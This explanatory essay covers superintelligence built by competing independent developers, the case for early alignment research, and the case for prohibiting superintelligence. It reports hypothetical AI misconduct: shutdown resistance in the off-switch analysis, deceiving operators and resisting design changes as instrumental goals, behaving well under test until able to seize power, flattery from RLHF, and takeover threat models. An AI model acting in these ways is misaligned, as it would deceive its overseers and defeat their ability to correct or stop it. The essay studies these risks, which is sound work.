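# Superintelligence built by independent developers, and the case for early alignment research

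## The scenario and the people in it

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would greatly exceed the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. No such system exists. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build AI that can do intellectual work in general, and some say they expect to go well past human ability. No single authority governs all of them. Mathematicians and writers began asking in the 1950s what would happen if someone built such a system. Since about 2000, a growing number of researchers have tried to work out how to make superintelligence safe before anyone can build it.

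### Terms

General AI, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work, across fields, about as well as a skilled person. A firm could give it a tax return, a faulty database and a draft lease, and each time get back roughly what a competent professional would have produced. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Companies use the term more loosely. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, calls building AGI its mission and describes it as "a system that can solve human-level problems", which doesn't specify how many problems or whose level. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), on 3 September 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra, a model it sells, as the beginning of the "AGI era".

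Most people start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence (ASI) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", quoted by Burden (2023) in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. While general AI might match a good drug chemist, a superintelligence might find in a week the drugs that the whole profession would have needed decades to find, using reasoning the best chemists could not follow. It would have a similar lead in law, programming, military planning and persuasion. Speed alone may not be enough for that. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) illustrated this with a sped-up dog's mind: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster, and "strong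 superhumanity" for a mind of a better kind.

The difference between "as good as a person" and "far beyond any person" matters most when somebody has to check the work. People know how to supervise a colleague of similar ability. They read the colleague's work, ask questions, and get a second opinion from an equally able person. None of this works well on a mind whose reasoning nobody can follow. A company can also think it has reached the first level but not the second. Less than three months after the "AGI era" announcement, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman described superintelligence as still ahead and asked for limits on how far it may exceed people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman treats it as a matter of degree. In a post from the same day, which appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control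 Question* (2026), he wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. In Bostrom's standard illustration, someone tells a very capable system to make one million paperclips and then shut down. The system makes them but can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps taking over more resources to recount them, because each recount makes success slightly more likely. It has followed the instruction but produced a result nobody wanted. Definitions differ on whose intentions count. Burden calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be one person, one institution or all of humanity. *Our new technical research agenda overview*, from the Machine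 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, is stricter and reserves "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. The difference matters in practice when there are many developers, because a system that faithfully serves one government would meet Burden's definition but might not meet MIRI's.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The design of an off switch shows why this could happen to careful engineers. Suppose the designers must assign a value to the system being off. Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI analysed the options, which Burden summarises. If the value is too low, the system has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If it is too high, the system has a reason to behave so badly that people press it. If the designers make the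 system indifferent, it has a reason to take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever they go wrong. The argument assumes that the system always maximises some expected score. Burden points out that humans do not obviously behave like that, and that nobody knows whether a superintelligence would.

Altman and Brockman write that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

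### What makes developers independent

Developers are independent when each decides for itself whether and how to build, with no common authority over them. In practice, they raise their own money, hire their own staff, answer to different governments and judge for themselves how dangerous the work is.

In a single supervised project, one body would decide how much testing is enough. If its engineers found a serious fault, the work could stop that day, and nobody would gain by carrying on. Among independent developers, a halt binds only the one who calls it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each decided alone to slow their work. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.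 On 30 November Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

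The separation between developers is incomplete, and it is weakest in funding. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it also sold about $26 billion of stock privately to seven companies, according to the Japanese newsletter *今週のAIニュース9選* (FORSMILE, 2026). One of the buyers was Google, which competes directly with Anthropic. The developers also hire from the same labour market. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic.

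AI developers in the United States and China are connected through hardware. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and argues that Chinese developers could not keep up without American help. The US Department of Commerce has since tightened its rules on how data centres elsewhere in Asia rent capacity to Chinese firms, and DeepSeek, one of those firms, is trying to move to chips from the Chinese maker Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Export rules therefore let one government slow another country's developers, but not require them to run safety tests.

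### How the idea developed

Alan Turing (1951) put the idea to a radio audience in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. The talk was for *The '51 Society*, a BBC programme made in Manchester whose regular panel included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Turing expected thinking machines to surpass people before long and at some stage to take control. He did not claim to have proved anything, and in a paper the year before he had conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on machine intelligence.

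The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. (Most people cite the paper as 1965, after the volume's copyright line.) Good's optimism depended on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

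Vinge added rivalry to the argument. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would be technically possible within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Even if every government feared the outcome, he argued, advances would bring such great economic and military advantages that banning them would only ensure that "someone else will get them first". He doubted that built-in rules would help much, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine weaker, and human competition would favour the dangerous version. Vinge had made most of the case that a race makes superintelligence hard to avoid and hard to make safe before any company was racing to build it.

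In *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity with belief in the Rapture. Burden thinks Rees's scepticism was reasonable at the time, because the early writers had no formal framework or observations to go on.

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which planned to build safe advanced AI itself. It later turned to the safety problem instead, and eventually took the name MIRI. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered the arguments and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. MIRI published its technical agenda for alignment at about the same time.

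Meanwhile, companies had begun to appear whose declared aim was general AI or something close to it. DeepMind opened in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. Musk and Altman were among the founders of OpenAI in 2015. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, Musk started xAI in 2023, and Meta named a department Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

Some of these founders were themselves worried about the danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he was working on AI risk by 2016 and wondered whether to be in the field at all. He concluded that a company which built carefully and did well commercially could lead its competitors to adopt better habits, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that a company has the most influence when it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds everyone up.

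### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the few developers who make them. These developers stay mostly the same, but their ranking changes. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts twelve large models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 from the same companies in the year to that point. The dates below come from the companies' announcements, as collected in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* covers Meta's release, and OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* covers those of DeepSeek and Tencent.

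| Developer | Country | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) |
| Google | United States; its laboratory DeepMind has its headquarters in London | Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November), Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) |
| Meta | United States | Muse Ember, a cheap model for repetitive tasks (November) |
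| xAI, part of SpaceX since February 2026 | United States | Grok 4.8, still in training on 10 November |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max (16 November) |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | China | GLM-5.3 |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 |

ByteDance and Baidu in China, and Thinking Machines Lab in the United States, also build large models. Which companies to count among the leaders is partly a matter of judgment. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American "frontier champions" against a changing group of dozens in China. In late November, Tom's Hardware put four American companies ahead of every Chinese one. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1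 Pro, had 47. Musk, asked how xAI's Grok 4.8 compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September, answered "Not as good", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

How far behind the Chinese developers are depends on the month and the test. In September, Chan and Castillo (2026) reported for the Associated Press that they were rapidly catching up (*China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.*). Two months later, Tom's Hardware cited an estimate of six to seven months by the research group Epoch AI and said the gap could grow to nine, though it added that Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, OhmyNews gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a score of 56.3 and DeepSeek's model 36.8 when neither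 may use tools. With search and code execution allowed, DeepSeek's model scores 63.9 and Opus 5 scores 63.6. Opus 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then, so the near-tie is little evidence of how the most advanced models compare. It does suggest that a lead measured in months is a rough average over different skills.

### Five views and four questions

People who take part in this argument mostly hold one of five views, or a mixture.

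- Researchers at MIRI and others of their mind hold that some alignment research is possible today and will make the later problem easier, so it should begin before the dangerous systems exist.
- Others want the law to forbid superintelligence, among them Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill for a ban features in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), likens a mere slowdown to driving a little slower through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.
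- Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for pacing, which means slowing progress by rule or agreement, without stopping it, so that work on the risks can keep up.
- A fourth group wants its own side to get there first, or simply fast, and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, gave the reason when he put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".
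- Sceptics, from Rees to the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, whose arguments against machine minds Vinge cites, think that superintelligence is far off, impossible or the wrong thing to plan for.

Mixed positions are common. Amodei, for example, wants to slow down but also says that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, which is Sacks's worry.

Much of the disagreement concerns four questions. The first is how many developers, if any, can build superintelligence. If none can, the other questions hardly matter. If two or three can, an agreement needs few signatures, but with Gul's figure of dozens it needs a great many. The second is whether competition makes developers less careful. Vinge expected it to, while Amodei grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but believes that good example can counteract it. The third is whether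 a slowdown can hold. Casar and Sanders are proposing a permanent ban, Amodei thinks a stop is infeasible but a slower pace is achievable, and Vinge would have expected somebody to break either. The fourth is whether alignment research can be ready in time. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely. MIRI's researchers want a theory that explains why trust in a system is justified, and wouldn't be satisfied with a system that merely seems to behave.

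## The case for starting alignment research early

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that alignment research should begin long before anyone can build a superintelligence. Soares and Fallenstein, two researchers at MIRI, released the paper as a technical report, and it came out as a book chapter in 2017.

1. People will probably build superintelligence. If progress in AI continues, machines will eventually exceed humans in general reasoning, whether that takes ten years or a hundred.
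2. Such a system will not behave well by default. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources, so the system has a reason to take resources that people are using, to deceive its operators and to resist changes to its design.
3. Making it behave well is hard. Its designers need a system that reliably pursues the goals they give it, a way to specify good goals, and a system that helps them correct it, because the first versions will contain mistakes.
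4. Researchers can study part of this problem before the systems exist.

They conclude that the work should start as soon as possible.

An earlier version, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), states the first premise more confidently. It says that, barring catastrophe, it seems clear that AI will one day reach human level and likely go on to superintelligence. The later version claims only that this will happen if progress continues. That is enough for the argument, since a danger can be worth preparing for even when it is only likely.

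The second premise is easier to attack. It concerns "nearly every goal" a machine could possibly have, but engineers do not choose goals at random. A company would try to give its system a helpful goal. Soares and Fallenstein answer that trying may not be enough. Designers might teach by example, labelling many scenes of happy people "good" and many scenes of needless suffering "bad". The simplest rule that fits the examples may be that human-shaped things imitating happiness are good, and a capable system might then manufacture smiling dolls. It could do this while understanding that its makers meant something else, just as people use contraceptives while knowing that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction. This reply shows how a well-meant goal can go wrong, but not how often that would happen.

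Soares and Fallenstein explain, in support of the third premise, why ordinary testing would not be enough to show that a superintelligence is safe. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a search program to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead found a way to use the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant, so the engineers would not have learned about it. Soares and Fallenstein expect a superintelligence to find far stranger solutions, so they want to understand why a system is safe as well as see it pass tests.

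The conclusion also depends on a claim missing from the list, that ordinary AI research will not produce the theory needed for alignment before it produces superintelligence. Soares and Fallenstein admit that theory often comes first. But they think engineers could build superintelligence using rules of thumb that nobody fully understands, and that people would then probably be unable to align it.

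### What early work looks like

Soares and Fallenstein wanted tractable problems, meaning ones concrete enough for somebody to make progress on immediately. This excluded most of the eventual work, which needs a working design to study. They also wanted uncrowded problems. Many people were already working on program verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), so they left it out, although they considered it crucial. They looked for focused problems, whose solutions would help people build aligned systems in particular.

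Finally, they chose problems that would be unsafe to delegate to machines. An automated engineer with poor vision could still do good work on computer vision, and it would have an incentive to improve its own sight. But if a system has a reason to deceive, nobody should trust its answer about how to prevent deception.

Their topics meet the demand for focus least well. The two concede that better theories of reasoning and decision-making might help people build capable systems of any kind. When developers are competing, publishing such work could contribute to alignment but also shorten the time left for it.

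One of the problems is defining what makes a decision good. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A standard way to choose is to hold the opponent's move fixed and compare the points for each choice. Defecting gives 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects, so a program that chooses this way defects.

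If the two programs are exact copies, they always make the same choice. Under the standard method, both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. The method fails because it includes outcomes in which the copies choose differently, which can never occur.

If the opponent makes the same choice only 98% of the time, cooperating earns 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 points on average, and defecting earns 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08. These calculations assume that the opponent's choice tends to match one's own, and when to assume this is an open problem. It is unclear whether a program counts as a copy if it follows the same method in a different programming language, or what "would happen" if a program did something that its own code rules out. Soares and Fallenstein think this matters for safety because other parties will often act on a good guess about what an advanced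 system will do. A system that reasons badly about such cases could do harm even with good goals.

Researchers could make progress on alignment without a superintelligence to experiment on. Soares and Fallenstein point to Mihály Bárász and colleagues, who modelled programs that read each other's code and act on what they can prove about each other. Some of these programs reliably cooperate in a single round of a game, yet opponents cannot exploit them.

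Computer chess is their example of how theory can help before a working system exists. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that works through the tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the whole tree, but after Shannon, programmers could say what a practical shortcut should approximate.

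### Why several developers strengthen the case

None of the four premises involves competitors, so even a single worldwide project would do well to prepare, but it could wait if the theory came late. Independent developers can't rely on each other to wait. An alignment method must therefore exist by the time the least careful developer capable of building superintelligence is ready to build it. The method must be public, or at least available to that developer, because a method that a careful company keeps secret can't help align anyone else's system. It must also have a small alignment tax, meaning that it requires little extra time or money and little capability is lost, or the developer may decline to use it.

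Some invented figures show how much the alignment tax matters. Developers A and B each need 24 months to build a superintelligence without aligning it, and B starts six months after A. A always takes the extra time to align its system, while B may not.

| Alignment tax | A finishes (aligned) | B finishes if it skips the tax | B finishes if it pays | Who is first if B skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
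| 10% (2.4 months) | Month 26.4 | Month 30 | Month 32.4 | A, by 3.6 months |
| 25% (6 months) | Month 30 | Month 30 | Month 36 | Neither |
| 50% (12 months) | Month 36 | Month 30 | Month 42 | B, by 6 months |

If both developers do the alignment work, A stays six months ahead whatever the alignment tax, but the size of the tax matters because one of them may skip the work. With a 10% tax, B finishes second even if only B skips it. With a 50% tax, skipping it turns B's six-month deficit into a six-month lead, and A, knowing this, has a reason to skip it too. Formal models of races can be used to calculate how strong that reason is.

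Even the scenario in the top row is unsafe, because B's unaligned system arrives 3.6 months after A's aligned one unless A can stop it or B changes its mind. So it isn't enough for only the most careful developer to have the method.

The table also assumes that the method is ready when A needs it. If researchers don't finish it until month 27, and A then takes another 2.4 months to apply it (a 10% tax), A finishes at month 29.4, barely ahead of B. Early research can help by producing the method sooner or by reducing the tax. Real leads may be shorter than A's. Amodei has said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a tax of about 8% would use up a two-month lead on a 24-month project.

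The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse to accept the alignment tax. If each has a 90% chance of accepting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten.

### When labour counts most

This does not mean that technical research should come first. In a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether an hour of work to reduce risks that threaten humanity's whole future is worth more now or later. He identified five effects, one of which favours waiting.

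One reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to address it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that another risk mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. She couldn't be blamed for not knowing this, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew what to work on.

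Course setting is better done early. If a movement is training specialists in one danger when it needs people who can work on several, each year it delays changing course adds more people with the wrong training. Ord counted his own essay as course setting.

He uses "self-improvement" to mean any lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, because the graduate has longer to use it. The same is true of gaining political influence or making an organisation less likely to collapse.

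Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades as it would now. Recruiting can do better, since recruits bring in others, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting early on could well yield a hundred hours of labour later. This growth levels off once the most interested people have joined, and he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or break it up.

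Serial depth is the number of steps in a project that must be done one after another, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. Suppose one research project consists of 120 separate tasks, each taking one person a year. A company can hire 120 people and finish in a year. Another project also needs 120 researcher-years, but in six steps, each of which takes ten people two years and depends on the result of the one before. Ten people would need twelve years. If extra staff can shorten each step to one year but no further, the project takes six years however many people the company hires, so a company that starts five years before it needs the result will finish a year late.

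The example assumes that alignment has such a structure, and nobody knows whether it does. Ord was less certain of serial depth than of the other effects he described. Based on cases he knew from business, he thought a head start of a couple of years might be enough, in which case serial depth would be a weak reason to begin decades ahead.

### Working on systems nobody has seen

The most serious objection to starting early is that researchers cannot foresee the systems they are trying to make safe. Soares and Fallenstein, for example, wrote before 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

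They had tried to guard against this by choosing problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would pose. They accepted that their work might prove irrelevant, but judged that making no preparations would be a substantially greater risk. They did not estimate either risk.

Ord conceded more, finding it quite plausible that direct research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. Work on growth or on setting a better course might be worth ten times as much done early. He had no data behind these figures and said that quantitative models would help. Experts surveyed at the time gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Since that left 25 to 35 years, he advised putting more of the first decade's effort into things that would keep their value whatever the systems turned out to be,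 such as money, influence and trained people, and leaving specialist technical work for later. Some early research would still be useful, mainly for its side effects. It could show whether a risk was credible, attract mainstream academics, and give a young movement a clear focus.

Two arguments from the same year agreed that work should start early but disagreed about what to do first. Soares and Fallenstein wanted theorists to start immediately, while Ord would have put much of that labour into recruitment and planning. Which advice was better depends on how general the theory is. An account of good decisions that holds for every possible agent should still apply if the technology changes, but a safety method for one kind of program may not.

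Ord later added an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt that partly restores the case for early research. Nobody knows when the danger will come, the field is growing, and each further year of work tends to achieve less than the one before. If the danger comes soon, few people will have worked on it, so each person's work will matter more.

Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in five years, after 100 researcher-years of alignment work, and a 90% chance of arriving in 25 years, after 10,000. If every doubling of the total reduces the risk by the same amount, the value of one extra year of work is proportional to one divided by the total. A year of work that helps only in the early case then has an expected value of 0.1 ÷ 100, or 0.001. A year that helps only in the late case has an expected value of 0.9 ÷ 10,000, or 0.00009. Work for the early case is therefore worth about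 eleven times as much, although that case is nine times less likely. These inputs are again invented, and a smaller difference between the two totals would shrink the advantage.

### Short and uncertain timelines

Ord's own forecast now leaves less time. In *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, he gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was still 2038 in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Robert Wiblin released in August. He could not rule out transformative AI arriving in nine months, though he thought that less likely.

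Ord advises people to plan for the whole range of possible dates. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, gives a wide range. In the forecast that Ord cites, the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that this will have happened by then, and about a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years. A minister who plans for a single date, whether the most likely or the most convenient of the credible ones, will be unprepared for the others. Ord compares choosing the convenient date to a mayor hearing that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is also a mistake, because Ord does not expect any until the events are under way.

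Short timelines change the weight of the considerations in his 2014 analysis. At a real return of 3% a year, an investment takes more than two decades to double and grows by only about 16% in five years. Recruits may still be in training when their skills are needed. Nearsightedness matters less, because researchers can experiment on systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. If solving the problem requires a chain of steps that takes six years, that is now a reason for alarm.

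Ord still thinks slow projects are the best choice for some people. A book needs about five years to have much effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so on this count the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Some people's best option, such as foundational research, a doctorate, or founding a field, takes five to ten years to produce results. He guesses that it remains the best about half the time once timelines are taken into account. Ten years earlier, he had not known what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners.

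The 80% figure gives the early and late cases equal weight, but Cotton-Barratt's reasoning gives the early case more. Ord acknowledges something similar, saying that how few people work on AI safety now, compared with the number he expects later, can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He recommends that governments do more to prepare for an early arrival, but suspects that specialists in AI risk may already be betting on that and neglecting plans for a later date. He also warns against plans that fit only the present, because by 2035 different companies might lead and export controls might have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own.

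### What people cannot leave to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue against relying on one aligned, very capable system to solve everything else, even if time is short. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. Institutions would not speed up to match, so they would have less time to make decisions. At ten times the historical pace, for example, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

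Soares and Fallenstein would not delegate certain problems to a machine because they could not trust it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that even a trustworthy machine may come too late to help. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or a company, and would then control the superintelligence that followed. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn the background to decisions they will have to make quickly. Countries are already setting norms on autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how large their drone armies become. AI researchers have influence while companies compete to hire them, but will lose most of it once AI has automated their work.

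Rival developers would also need to agree to share the benefits of superintelligence before one of them builds it. The United States and China, for example, could each promise that, if it wins, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that both would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has superintelligence, it no longer has that reason to share. The promise would have to bind the winner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such commitments are very hard to make credible.

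They do leave some problems for later. Nanotechnology will probably arrive late in the process, so they see limited value in preparing for it now, beyond having a few people who understand it.

All of this supposes that somebody succeeds in aligning superintelligence. Commenting on MacAskill and Moorhouse's forum announcement of the paper, Greg Colbourn objected that nobody had shown this to be possible even in theory. Moorhouse replied that a serious risk of AI takeover does not make other preparation worthless. Other things being equal, someone who puts that risk at 60% should value work against takeover 60 times as highly as someone who puts it at 1%. But they should still value other preparation about 0.4 times as highly, because it matters in 40% of futures instead of 99%.

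Colbourn put the risk at about 90% and did not think research could reduce it in time. He wanted a global moratorium until someone could build superintelligence safely or the world agreed to accept the remaining risk.

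## The case for prohibiting superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

Colbourn's position is close to MIRI's. After two decades of work on alignment, MIRI's researchers think the problem could easily take several generations to solve, and that the world won't have that long unless governments stop everyone from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares made this case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025), which both men reviewed, sets out similar reasoning step by step.

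### From human ability to extinction

MIRI's researchers see no reason for AI progress to stop at human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can sometimes give a machine ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can improve by playing against itself, while the results of most scientific or political work can't be scored so quickly. Go is therefore good evidence that human ability is not a natural limit, but weaker evidence of how fast machines will pass it in other fields.

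A system that can finish long, difficult tasks will behave as if it has a goal. Stockfish, the leading chess program, changes its plan whenever its opponent blocks it, but it keeps playing to win. MIRI's researchers expect similar persistence from any system that can run a large engineering project, because such projects constantly meet obstacles. The system needs no feelings or survival instinct to be dangerous, because people who try to switch it off or change its goal are also obstacles to that goal.

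This would matter less if developers could choose the goal, but they do not write a modern AI system line by line. They run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system will aim at in a new situation. MIRI's researchers compare this process to natural selection, which gave people a taste for sugar and fat that served them well until they invented junk food. They expect training to produce similar stand-ins for the intended goal. One widely used training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate a system's answers and makes highly rated answers more likely. This already encourages flattery, and the method fails when the raters cannot understand the work.

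Developers fix today's models by trial and error, but with a superintelligence, the first serious failure could kill the people who would have learned from it. According to MIRI's researchers, tests on weaker systems can't show that a superintelligence would be safe, because a system that has no chance of taking power is in a different situation from one that does. They compare such tests to judging whether a politician would abuse power from how he plays a board game when he knows he is being watched. A system with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well until it could take power.

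MIRI's researchers think the outcome of building a superintelligence would be the same for a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship, because none of them would control it. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

### Why restraint by most developers is not enough

If MIRI is right, a careful company that stops work protects nobody, including itself, as long as another company continues. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, estimate how soon other developers would catch up if only some stopped. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might reach the present frontier in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce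 the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach it in a couple of years.

The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has nearly universal membership, and people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the weapons anyway, and the world has so far survived. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence, whoever builds it, would be comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, a superintelligence treaty that worked only as well as the nuclear one would fail, because a few developers would still build one.

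Having several developers is dangerous even if all of them are careful. Suppose five developers each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 90% chance of aligning it. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The argument assumes that the first aligned system does not prevent the others from being built or protect people from them. Someone who expects it to do either has a reason to want a careful developer to finish first.

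### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The public could therefore refuse even if a proof of safety satisfied every expert.

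The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on AI, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* also lists evangelical leaders, former Irish president Mary Robinson, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement has gathered more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the institute's polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. Because the institute was campaigning for the statement, its poll is weak evidence of how people would vote after hearing the drawbacks of a prohibition.

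In an open letter in March 2023, the same institute asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. That pause would have covered the next generation of ordinary chatbots, and could have ended after six months even if no safety problem had been solved. The 2025 statement covers only superintelligence and sets no end date. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Yet a safety requirement that nobody knows how to meet is in effect a ban until someone learns how, and the statement does not specify who would decide that it had been met.

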